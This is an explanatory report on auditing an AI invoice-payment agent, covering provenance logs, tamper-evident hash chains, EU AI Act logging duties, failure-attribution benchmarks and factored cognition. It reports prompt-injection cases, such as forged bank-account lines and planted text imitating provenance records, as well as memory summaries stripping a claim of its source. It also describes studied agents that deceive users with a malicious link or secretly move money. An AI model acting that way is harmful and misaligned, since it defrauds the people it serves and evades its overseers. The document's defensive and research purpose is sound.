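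The payment details also have to bypass any model that has seen other invoices. If the coordinator is a language model and writes the amount into its request to the Payer, every record it received that morning becomes a possible source of that amount. The single-use right prevents this, though the coordinator still chooses when to deliver it. An auditor may therefore be able to use the email and the ledger entry to explain what the company paid, but not why it paid on that day.

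A search result can depend on data that the search did not return. The Matcher found one open order and no earlier payment, and the second finding depends on the whole ledger at that moment. So the log should contain the search and its exact time as well as the entry it returned. In the double-payment case, the times of the two searches would reveal the fault.

Finally, the log must cover every route that data can take. A shared folder is an obvious route, and the cache on the server that runs the model is a less obvious one. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests by Zhang and Yang in which an agent abandoned a line of work and removed it from the prompt, but the server kept the cache. The leftover cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and even a complete log of the prompts would not have included the cause.

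Even when all these assumptions hold, much of the gain comes from keeping contexts small, which a single agent can also do. If version one started with a fresh context for each invoice, its payment would also depend on about one email and one ledger result. The split would keep two smaller advantages: the Reader's record in the middle of the trail, and the limit that the email can affect the payment only through a few fields.

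### Possible influence and real influence

Zhang describes the causal links in Agent libOS as structural relations among records and does not claim that they show what caused a model to produce a particular output. A link between an email and a payment therefore does not prove that the email changed the payment. For each model call, the system records which stored items it included or left out, why, and whether it shortened them. It cautiously treats every possible influence as real, so data labels such as "confidential" or "untrusted" pass to the output even if the model seems to have ignored the labeled item.

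Zhang also distinguishes complete evidence from safe behaviour. In 33 scripted tasks with no live model, every effect that Agent libOS carried out had a matching audit entry. This shows that the logging worked in those tasks, but a harmful payment with full records would also have counted as complete.

Provenance records can also confuse what influenced an outcome with what justified it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes what happened, what influenced an outcome, and what evidence supports it. An injected line about a new bank account may influence a payment without justifying it, while a valid purchase order would support the payment even if the model never consulted it. An auditor looking for an attack needs to trace what influenced the payment, and one checking whether the payment was proper needs to trace the evidence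 that supports it. None of the benchmarks in the survey's catalogue tests the whole chain of provenance.

To find out whether an item influenced a payment, an investigator can remove it, rerun the model and see if the result changes. Zhang mentions a system called AttriGuard that uses such reruns to judge whether a tool call came from the user's request or from untrusted text. Each comparison needs several runs because a model may give different answers to the same input, as it did in Jing's tests. Splitting the agent doesn't show which items influenced the payment, but it can make this testing practical by reducing the number of items to test. At 20 runs per item, testing 40 items takes 800 runs, while testing two takes 40. Some items may matter only in combination, and there are 780 pairs among 40 items but only one among two.

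### Memory and summaries

Shared memory can bring back the sources that the split removed. Suppose the Reader keeps notes about suppliers, each summarising ten earlier emails, and loads 30 notes before it opens each new email. Every payment then has 300 old emails among its possible sources, as well as the new one. The diagram has not changed, and the log may still contain only one `used` link to "supplier notes".

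*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents whose behaviour depends on information stored in earlier sessions. One of its requirements is that provenance survives whenever an agent stores, combines or revises information. It warns that a summary can lose the exact identifier or date that a later action needs and still score well on tests of general recall. For example, an invoice note that reads "usual dispute with the Lyon supplier, now settled" might be a fair summary, but an auditor could not use it to find the invoice.

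A summary can also make a claim appear more trustworthy than its source. An email that claims a supplier has changed banks may enter memory as "the supplier has changed banks", without the attribution. In work that Shah and Kathrotia cite, Zhan and colleagues found this kind of loss in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. When they labelled each stored memory with its source's level of authority, the unauthorised actions caused by the loss stopped.

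Labels are hard to keep accurate when text from several sources is combined into one paragraph. If a summary takes the lowest trust label of anything in it, a single outside email makes the whole paragraph untrusted, and the label no longer separates trusted material from untrusted. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, tracking the source of each claim, or replacing old material with placeholders instead of rewriting it. With any of these methods, the original must remain available so that an auditor can trace the text back to it.

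### Auditing every transfer

Shah and Kathrotia propose to record every point at which an agent's information moves from one place to another. They call the code around the model the harness, and identify eight such transfers:

- an observation, when outside text enters the context
- context assembly, which loads rules and memories into the prompt
- compaction, which shortens a long history
- a memory write
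- consolidation, which merges stored memories
- an action
- a rollback to an earlier state
- delegation to another agent

Each transfer produces one record. It identifies the input and output, with trust labels for both, and includes the time, the component responsible, any approval and the checks that ran. For actions, the harness also counts how often the agent has used each approval, because an agent that retries or restarts can otherwise use one approval several times. If the system crashes after a clerk approves a payment and the agent then makes a second payment, an auditor could see from the count that it relied on the same approval.

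Shah and Kathrotia tested the design by comparing different logs on 240 runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault. The faults fell into six groups, including lost instructions, reused approvals and hostile text with a forged source.

| Log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trace of agent events (OpenTelemetry) | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
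| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Removing the fields that connect inputs to outputs reduced the share of faulty runs in which the records led to the right step from 98.3% to 48.3%. The comparison favours transfer records, because Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that occur at the eight transfers, and most of those never appear in a log of tool calls. The figures show what the extra fields can reveal about known types of fault, but they don't reliably indicate how often anyone will find the cause of an ordinary failure.

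Of the eight transfers, only delegation requires more than one agent. The other seven also occur in version one, where a developer could record them just as well, so the gains in the table come mostly from better logging, not from the split.

### Keeping the log intact, small and private

An investigator has to know that nobody has altered the log since January. Nian and colleagues rank the protection in four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry undetected. At level 1, the system allows additions but no deletions or reordering. Level 2 adds a hash chain. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short fingerprint, and each entry *rᵢ* gets a fingerprint that also depends on the one before:

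$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i)$$

The symbol ∥ means that the two texts are joined. If somebody changes entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do those that follow. However, a person who controls the whole log can recalculate every later fingerprint, or delete the last hundred entries and leave a shorter but valid chain. Level 3 adds digital signatures, which outsiders can check without relying on the system. Keeping a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere else also makes it possible to detect entries missing from the end.

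Shah and Kathrotia describe the Agent Flight Recorder, which groups its fingerprints and can publish a summary of them on a public ledger. In tests on artificial data, it detected edits, deletions, reordering and attempts to present two versions of the log. Agent libOS offers weaker protection. Its interface only allows additions to the audit history, but an administrator with direct access to the database can alter it. Few of the works that Wang and colleagues surveyed reported any protection against tampering.

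An intact log can still contain false information. If the Reader returned the wrong account, a hash chain preserves that error. Text inside an email can also imitate a provenance record. In the replay study by Kekatos and colleagues, one planted line defeated a simple provenance check on most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. They fixed this by linking each tool result to the call that requested it and ignoring claims about origin in the text. Shah and Kathrotia list two open problems: an attacker may steer the agent onto an unlogged route, or flood the log with events.

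The records take little space and add little delay. Shah and Kathrotia measured an average of 524 bytes per record and median delays between 12.5 and 81.6 microseconds, depending on the type of transfer. A run with a thousand transfers produces about half a megabyte of records, so a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte. These figures exclude the full text, which the system stores elsewhere. Agents that work by looking at a screen need far more space, from hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes for a thousand transfers, because the system has to store the screenshots, which can't be retrieved from a page once it changes.

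Privacy may be harder to manage than storage. Version two keeps emails, ledger entries and payments in separate components, but a complete log brings them together, so anyone who can read it can see information that the design withheld from nearly every component. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping the text in a restricted or encrypted store and putting only keyed hashes of the identifiers in the log. If the hashes weren't keyed, an attacker could hash likely bank account numbers, which follow a known format, until one matched.

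A hash can confirm that a given email is the one the Reader processed, but it cannot recover an email the company has deleted. Agent libOS lets its operator reduce old records of model calls and outside actions from full text to a summary, and later to a hash, while keeping the links between them. An auditor could then still follow the links but could no longer read the original text. Shah and Kathrotia want the original text kept for as long as any memory drawn from it remains in use, which could be years. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that such records can conflict with the duty under European data protection law to keep no more personal data than necessary, but do not offer a way to reconcile the two.

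### Logging duties in European law

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page reproduces, will require systems the Act classifies as high-risk to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and monitor how it operates.

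The duty does not apply yet. It was due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. Under *Article 113* of the Act, the duty now begins on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI systems covered by the product safety laws listed in Annex I. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, attributes the delay to late technical standards and late appointment of national authorities. Under the same text, a type of system already lawfully on the market before the relevant date can stay there without new obligations until its design changes significantly. Dividing an existing agent into components could well count as such a change.

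An assistant that only pays supplier invoices would probably not count as high-risk. For high-risk systems, Article 12 mostly states what the logs are for and lets the provider choose which fields to record. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not require a record of what passed between components, provenance links, or protection against tampering. A provider could therefore comply with it and still have a log that lacks the information to settle many of an auditor's questions.

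*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, interprets Article 12 more strictly. It argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI systems share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. If a clerk approved the January payment, for example, an ordinary log would show the approval and its time. An investigator would also need to know what was on the screen to judge whether the clerk could have noticed the changed account.

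## Finding the component that caused a failure

Even if the log of the January payment is complete and trustworthy, someone still has to decide which entry explains the loss. Failure attribution means identifying the component responsible and the decisive step, where the run went wrong. Dividing the system helps at least by giving investigators separate components to identify. Since 2025, researchers have collected failed runs to measure how often attributions are correct, but they have mostly tested language models, rather than human investigators, on reading the traces.

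### The test behind a verdict

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, follow the usual definition, in which the decisive step is the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Let *τ*⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run with step *t* corrected and everything after it continuing from there, and let Ω be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{step } t \text{ is wrong and } \Omega(\tau^{(t)}) = 1\,\}$$

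and the responsible component is the one that acted at step *t*\*.

Suppose an invoice for 1,480 euros passes through version two of the invoice assistant:

1. The Reader returns a record with the amount 1,840.
2. The Matcher finds the supplier's open order, which is for 1,480, and reports "match".
3. The Payer pays 1,840.

If the Reader had returned 1,480, the company would have paid the right amount without any change in the other two components' behavior. Step 1 is therefore decisive, and the Reader is responsible. A "no match" at step 2 would also have prevented the overpayment, but step 2 comes later, and a "no match" would have left the invoice unpaid. Step 3 isn't an error if the Payer's job is to pay what it is told to pay.

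In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, taking each component's role into account. If the developer had told the Matcher to compare amounts, the run could still have recovered after step 1, so the Matcher would be at fault under this rule. An auditor can use the first rule to find where the wrong number came from and the second to find the safeguard that failed, but a report that names one component needs to state which rule it follows. The choice hardly matters in version one, because the same agent misread the amount and failed to check it.

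*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also marks the origin of a failure, which is the earliest step where the run deviated in a way that led to the failure. The origin can come before the decisive step.

Most labels depend on an expert's opinion of what would have happened. *AgenTracer* (2025) instead replays runs with corrected actions to see which correction changes the outcome. This is closer to the definition, although a model may behave differently on a second run for unrelated reasons.

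### Three ways to search a trace

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Experts labelled each run with one responsible component and one decisive step. In 126 runs, software assembled the team of agents for the task. The other 58 are usually longer and come from a team that people designed.

The benchmark's creators tried three ways of having a model search for the fault. The model could read the whole trace at once, read one step at a time until it thought it had reached the mistake, or use binary search, repeatedly choosing the half of the remaining trace that contained the mistake. Chen and colleagues report that reading the whole trace originally identified the component at fault in 51.1% to 54.3% of runs, but the step where the mistake occurred in only 12.5% to 13.5%. Reading one step at a time was best for finding that step.

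These scores are out of date, but Deng and colleagues repeated the three searches with newer models. The table shows their results with one of those models, GLM-5.2.

| Search method | Right component | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |

Reading the whole trace gives a model the final result and each component's assigned role, which helps it choose a component. It can also pick the wrong step and still name the right component, if the same component made the actual mistake. Its answer is usually near the mistake (last column). Reading step by step makes the model examine each message closely, which helps it find the exact step. However, it may stop at a slip that a later component corrects, because it hasn't read what happens next. This explanation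 fits the figures, but the experiments did not test it directly.

Reading step by step did not keep its advantage in later studies. Binary search identified the exact step more often with all three models Deng and colleagues used. On the longer traces Chen and colleagues collected, reading the whole trace at once was more accurate than either of the other methods at identifying both the component and the step.

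Naming the right component also doesn't prove that the model understood the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a simple program that looks for error messages, retries, repetition and drift from the task. On the 58 hand-designed runs, the program and GPT-4o each found the exact step 17.2% of the time, but the program named the right component more often (65.5% versus 50.0%).

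### What the component had in front of it

The traces in Who&When show what each component wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that, for at least 21% of the benchmark's failures, developers could not reliably identify the cause from such logs.

The TraceElephant benchmark is built from 220 failed runs of three systems. Captain-Agent assembles a team for each task, Magentic-One has a coordinator and a fixed team, and SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software. For every step, the trace includes the instructions, earlier messages and other context the model received, its output, and any tool results. The trace also includes the system's configuration and design.

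Given each component's inputs and outputs, plus the configuration and design documents, an attribution agent based on GPT-4o identified the right component in 65.9% of runs and the exact step in 30.3%. With outputs alone, it did so in 54% and 17%. Removing only the inputs reduced accuracy more than removing only the configuration and design documents, especially for exact steps, where accuracy fell from 30% to 19%. A developer who can log only one more thing should therefore log each component's inputs. Letting the agent rerun parts of the task to test its guesses raised step accuracy only to 33.3%.

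In most of these tests, the model's input also included the correct answer to the task or whether the software tests had passed. An auditor who learns that 40,000 euros are missing is closer to this situation. Without that information, the static method found 59.1% of components and 26.1% of steps. Those figures are more relevant to an auditor who reviews runs for errors nobody has reported.

Early faults were the hardest to locate. In Magentic-One, the model found the exact step for 8% of faults in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle and 52% at the end. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may show no effect until a later search fails. Planners and coordinators caused 18% to 29% of the failures, so in a divided system the component that reports the visible error may only have followed their instructions.

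### More than one defensible cause

All these scores assume that each run has one correct answer. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to review 289 failed runs independently and mark every step that helped cause the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, all three marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and a single expert marked 56.1%.

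Some of the disagreement concerned strategy. For one task, an expert might expect an agent to search the web first and blame the agent that began by writing code, while another expert considers that start reasonable and looks for a later error. *DoVer* (2025) describes another difficulty. When a run contains several attempts at the same task, each attempt can have its own mistake, so it is unclear which single step was decisive for the whole run.

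In and colleagues deliberately gave their experts no rule for choosing among causes, which probably increased the disagreement. Chen and colleagues gave theirs a precise definition and asked for one answer per run. Before these experts discussed difficult cases, their agreement was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People therefore agree somewhat more readily on which component was responsible than on when the failure occurred, at least if they share a rule.

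To score models, In and colleagues ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them and compared that ranking with the model's. A perfect ranking scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs of the hand-designed system and 0.79 on the shorter automatic runs, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. They conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. Such benchmarks do penalize a model for naming a defensible alternative, but a ranking score isn't comparable with the share of exact steps a model finds, and 0.44 leaves plenty of room for improvement on long runs.

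Their study also measured how long the work takes people, which few studies do. Each expert spent about 31 minutes on a hand-designed run, which averaged 33 steps, and 14 minutes on an automatic run, which averaged eight. The experts had to explain each fault they marked and describe a better action, so an investigator who only wants the main cause might be faster.

### Following an error from step to step

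Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, tries to reconstruct how an error reached the result. A language model first identifies which steps used information from earlier steps, and lists the steps that may have broken the task's requirements. It then traces where each suspicious step got its information and whether later steps adopted or corrected the error. Finally, the model chooses a decisive step based on whether a correct action was possible there and would have changed the outcome.

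In one run from Who&When, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16 another agent compared it with a second ranking but overlooked one film, and at step 19 the system answered that the lists had five films in common, when they had six. DeFA traced the answer back to step 16 and found that the missing film was in the retrieved table. It therefore attributed the error to the comparison rather than the web search, as the human experts had.

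DeFA identified the right component in 72.3% of all 184 runs and the exact step in 52.7%. It beat all seven competing methods on both measures, and the best of them, using the same model, found the exact step in 43.5% of runs. These October 2026 results are a reasonable guide to the best current performance. However, DeFA found the exact step in only 17.2% of long traces (33 to 130 steps).

The links between steps clearly improved accuracy. When Deng and colleagues removed them from the final decision but kept the same candidate steps, exact-step accuracy fell to 40.2%. DeFA has to infer the links from text, and it can miss real links or add false ones. A system with good provenance records could supply many of them directly. *CoLFA* (2026) also uses hand-offs between agents to choose which steps a model should examine. But better-organised records may not be enough alone. In *Adaptive Influence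 Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), structured logs raised exact-step accuracy from 46.4% to 48.8% on the automatic part of Who&When. Letting the model build and explore a graph of influences raised it to 55.2%.

DeFA scores much higher on a newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, where it identified the faulty component in 85.4% of a sample of text traces and the faulty step in 80.3%. The benchmark's 12,326 failed runs began as successful ones. Its developers inserted an error at a known step in each run and, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, kept the run only if the error made it fail. The labels therefore rest on a causal test rather than an expert's opinion.

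Inserted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones. GLM-5.2, simply given the whole trace, found 69.7% of the faulty steps in this sample, compared with 17.9% on Who&When, so the benchmark accounts for much of the difference in DeFA's scores too. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a classifier that processes the words of one step at a time and cannot compare steps. Using only the agents' written reasoning, it found the faulty step in 95.2% of runs from one system and in every run from another. It could not have compared a figure such as 1,840 with the 1,480 in the mail, so it must have found the errors by their wording.

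DeFA uses general models that were not trained on the benchmark's labels, so it is less likely to depend on such cues. Xu and Gao found a second cue in one system: the written reasoning stopped at the faulty step. When they added plausible reasoning after that point, models trained on the labels lost 31 to 99 percentage points, while untrained models lost at most nine. But the 80.3% is still a poor predictor of results on real failures. On another benchmark, a similar word classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones.

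### Failures that belong to the design

Attribution benchmarks require a component as the answer even when a missing instruction better explains the failure. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks with the help of six expert annotators. Their taxonomy, MAST, sorts failures into 14 types in three groups.

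| Group | Share of failures | What it might look like in the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Nobody told the Matcher to compare amounts |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | The Reader reports that an invoice replaces another, and the coordinator ignores it |
| Verification | 23.5% | The Matcher compares the amounts and still accepts the wrong one |

In the first example, correcting the Reader's output would fix one payment, but the next misread amount would still get through. The lasting fix is a new instruction for the Matcher, even though it followed the instructions it had. An investigator who looks only for a faulty component would miss this fix. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem when they reran failed tasks. Many failures came from the design of the system, and correcting one step might not make the whole run succeed, so they checked only whether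 the next three steps improved. The double payment is even harder to fix because no component was faulty.

MAST shows that design and coordination matter a great deal, but its three totals do not show what share of failures lies between components, with no single owner. The largest type in the first group is needless repetition of steps (15.7% of all failures), and the largest in the second is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action (13.2%). Either can occur within a single agent. Verification failures may also have an obvious owner if one component had the job of checking.

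Separate contexts can change which failures occur. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their information private, as the components of version two do. It argues that some MAST types, including lost conversation history and repeated steps, depend on a shared process and don't arise when each agent has its own context. Other failures occur only between agents with separate contexts, such as when one agent never discovers that another has the ability it needs. Missing checks occur in systems with either shared or separate contexts. In a pipeline that estimated probabilities, *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that later stages settled on a confident answer without checking whether earlier stages had supplied any real evidence. The invoice assistant makes the same mistake when it pays 1,840 euros.

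### The comparison with a single agent

Component accuracy is higher than step accuracy partly because there are fewer components than steps to choose from. With five components and 30 steps, a random guess is right 20% of the time for the component and about 3% of the time for the step. Identifying the component still saves work. If each component took six steps, the investigator can start with those six and ignore the other 24, whereas with an undivided agent they would have to consider all 30.

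But an investigator can also narrow the search by time. On Who&When, DeFA's answer was within three steps of the labelled mistake in 71.7% of runs, almost exactly as often as it named the right component. Those seven steps are few enough to read, and a single agent's trace can be divided the same way. The comparison somewhat overstates how much the time window narrows the search, because seven steps can cover most of a short run.

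No published study appears to have given the same tasks to a divided system and a single agent, kept equally good logs of both, and compared how easily people or models find the fault. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), an overview of the field, describes research on single-agent failures and on multi-agent failures as separate efforts with different sets of traces.

TraceElephant comes closest, because it includes one single-agent system and treats its planning, coordination and tool-use modules as components. The same attribution method had nearly the same success on all three systems:

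| System | Right component | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent (team assembled for each task) | 67.1% | 30.6% |
| Magentic-One (fixed team with a coordinator) | 67.0% | 30.8% |
| SWE-Agent (single agent) | 63.6% | 29.6% |

These figures provide no evidence that separate agents make the decisive step much easier to find. They are inconclusive, because SWE-Agent repaired software while the other two answered general questions and searched the web. Differences in task difficulty could hide a real advantage or disadvantage of division.

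These benchmarks also do not vary the permissions or interfaces that distinguish a least-authority system. Chen and colleagues describe agents that reason and communicate mainly in natural language. Ruling out components by their authority and checking the Reader's record against the mail should both help find the cause of a misread amount, but the published accuracy figures do not measure either step.

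A direct test would insert the same misread amount into version one and version two, record what the model received at every step in both, and time investigators as they look for the error. *Who&When Pro* has a method for inserting errors and includes both single-agent and multi-agent runs, though it would need matched tasks. Investigators would also have to recommend a repair, because someone who correctly blames the Reader may still fail to give the Matcher an instruction to compare amounts.

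## Judging small subtasks instead of whole tasks

Failure attribution starts once somebody knows that a run has failed. The missing 40,000 euros made the failure obvious in the case of the January payment. But suppose a company has an agent read 300 supplier contracts and report which ones to renegotiate. Nobody can tell whether the report is right without redoing most of the work, and some clauses may be too technical for anyone in the company to judge. Factored cognition, a proposal for such cases, divides the work into many small questions, in the hope that people who can't judge the whole report can judge the answers one at a time.

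### A tree of questions

Ought, a non-profit research group that tested factored cognition with people, introduces the idea on its *Factored Cognition* project page with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, which is enough time to look up facts but too little to learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. The person may also delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who have 15 minutes each and return their answers immediately. If every copy can call on 100 more, two levels supply 10,100 helpers. The questions form a tree with the original at the top, and each worker sees only their own question, a little context and the answers to the questions they delegated.

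*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the tree into a training method called iterated amplification. A person *H* divides a question into subquestions, copies of a model *X* answer them, and *H* combines the answers. Together, *H* and the copies form a system, Amplify*ᴴ*(*X*), that should be somewhat better than *X* alone. *X* is then trained to give the same answers as the system. As *X* improves, so does the system, which gives *X* better answers to learn from.

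Their main example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. *H* might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and the construction question splits into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. Somebody who could not judge the whole comparison might still notice that the "comparable" projects were all in countries with much lower wages. Ought's *Factored Cognition* tutorial calls this checking process-based because people supervise the steps of the reasoning. It contrasts this with outcome-based systems, where people supervise only the final result.

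Christiano and colleagues explain that iterated amplification discards the tree of subtasks during training, and that the finished model will generally not solve problems the way the tree did. It may learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. An auditor can inspect the subtasks only if the system still works through them when it does the job.

### Small tasks and narrow permissions

Factored cognition limits how much a worker has to consider and how much a judge has to read, while least authority limits what a worker can do. A developer can have either without the other. Version one of the invoice assistant could answer "Are these two amounts equal?" as a separate question, and a clerk could check the answer in seconds, but the agent would still be able to pay anyone. A component that could only read one contract and return "enforceable" or "not enforceable" would have almost no power,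 but the clerk could not judge its answer.

The two limits overlap in what a component can read, since a worker that receives only one paragraph of a contract cannot leak the rest. But least authority divides a system by what each component is allowed to do, and that division may not produce questions that anyone can judge. In version two, the Matcher answers a clear question, whether an invoice matches an open order. The coordinator decides what should happen next, which is much harder to assess from a single message.

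### The argument and its premises

The case for checking pieces rests on four premises:

1. The task splits into questions that workers can answer with little context.
2. People can judge each answer more easily than the whole result.
3. If every answer is correct, the result is correct.
4. If an answer is wrong, somebody will find it.

The question "Should the company pay this invoice?" comes close to satisfying all of these premises. It splits into whether the supplier is on file, whether there is an open order, whether the amounts agree, and whether the company has already paid. A clerk can check each answer against the ledger. But a clerk could also judge the whole question easily, so splitting it adds little. The premises are less likely to hold for tasks that people cannot judge whole, which are the tasks factored cognition is for.

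### Which tasks split

Christiano and colleagues tested their training method on five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest route between two of 64 points. The model learned almost as fast as one trained directly on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the problem, while the directly trained model needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hand-written algorithm split the questions, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can split real tasks. They also warn that solving the parts of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

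Ought (2018) describes two web apps it used to try splitting tasks among people. In Mosaic, participants answered questions by asking further questions. Relay, which Ought used for programming puzzles, let participants divide the work however they liked.

The best recent evidence on which tasks can be split is *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026). The researchers had the model GPT-5-mini divide each question into subtasks, answer them and state its confidence in each answer. A person had to answer any subtask where its confidence was below 0.8, and GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one. The questions were those where the model was least confident. Each had about nine subtasks on average, of which people had to answer about two. The table gives the number of correct answers, taking the majority where several people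 answered.

| Type of question | Questions | People alone | People with subtasks | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of factual lookups | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Comprehension of long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Puzzles and reasoning | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Spotting a deceptive AI assistant | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
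| All | 122 | 43 | 36 | 46 |

The groups are small, so a difference of two or three answers means little. Chains of lookups suit the method because each fact is a separate question that a person can search for. The gain on long stories is almost no evidence about human judgment, because people had to answer only 0.5% of the subtasks and the score is the same as the model's own.

The failure on deception is too consistent to be due to chance, and Xu and colleagues found the cause by reading the subtasks. In one conversation, an AI tutor giving gardening advice tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided this into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks were about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. Participants could see the original question of whether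 the assistant's behaviour was suspicious, but none of the subtasks covered it.

Version two of the invoice assistant has the same gap, because none of its components is assigned to check whether an invoice looks fraudulent. An overseer could approve every component's work without anyone having considered whether the invoice was fraudulent.

This gap can be reduced. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) tests a revised method in which the model first states the overall objective and then explains how each subtask serves it. People also review the final answer. On 106 transcripts of agents that may be sabotaging their task, groups of three people using this method were right 71.7% of the time. All six transcripts of this kind in the table above had failed. But the model, Gemini 3 Flash, also scored 71.7% alone. Calling every transcript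 suspicious would score nearly as well, at 67%, if the set has the same mix of honest and dishonest agents as the one Xu and colleagues used.

### Whether a piece is easier to judge

In Ought's most informative experiment (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims and short quotes, and a second expert chose quotes that undermined it. Participants who had not read the review each judged a single step, such as how likely a subclaim was to be true given its quotes, or how likely the main claim was given its subclaims. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if every step did.

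| What the judges saw | True claims that passed | False claims that passed | Verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Single steps of a case with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

People who had seen only fragments could therefore reject most false claims, though they also rejected more than half of the true ones. These results are fragile because Ought chose the passing mark for each row after seeing the data, and with other marks only 60% of the claims that passed were true. The last two rows are too close to show that dividing a case into subclaims is better than giving people the relevant quotes. The experiment collected 2,722 judgments, and people often gave very different estimates for the same step.

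Some steps were hard because the judges had so little context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotes, the reviewer called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "brats", which made the claim seem more likely than not. The claim was easier to judge from the full review, which made it very unlikely because one of the group was a college graduate and the reviewer was calling adults immature. But that evidence was scattered through about 5,000 characters, and the second expert could not fit it into a 200-character quote.

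Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a novel, then to summarise those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People could judge the work quickly without having read the novel, because they compared each summary only with the text it was based on. The model produced sensible summaries of entire books, but they were as good as human-written summaries for only about 5% of the books. The experiment shows that people can supervise a long task by judging its pieces, but also that manageable pieces do not guarantee a good result. For example, a letter in chapter 2 may seem trivial to someone judging that chapter's summary, even if the ending depends on it.

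Those experiments used films and novels, which most people could judge as a whole if they had time. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a much harder task, deciding whether a new AI system is safe to deploy. Somebody could divide this into questions about individual experiments, but one of those questions would be how relevant an experiment on a different model is to the new system. Experts disagree about such things, and dividing the question further doesn't settle the disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues point out that existing methods assume a single person can judge each piece correctly. They still consider division useful if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but it is not yet known whether that is true of safety research.

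### From correct answers to a correct result

Suppose a result depends on 50 answers, all of which have to be right, and each is right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61.$$

So a system whose parts are almost always right gives a wrong result about two times in five. For a 99% chance of a correct result, each answer would have to be right about 99.98% of the time. In training, Christiano and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly with each level of the tree, because an answer at one level needs several correct answers from the level below.

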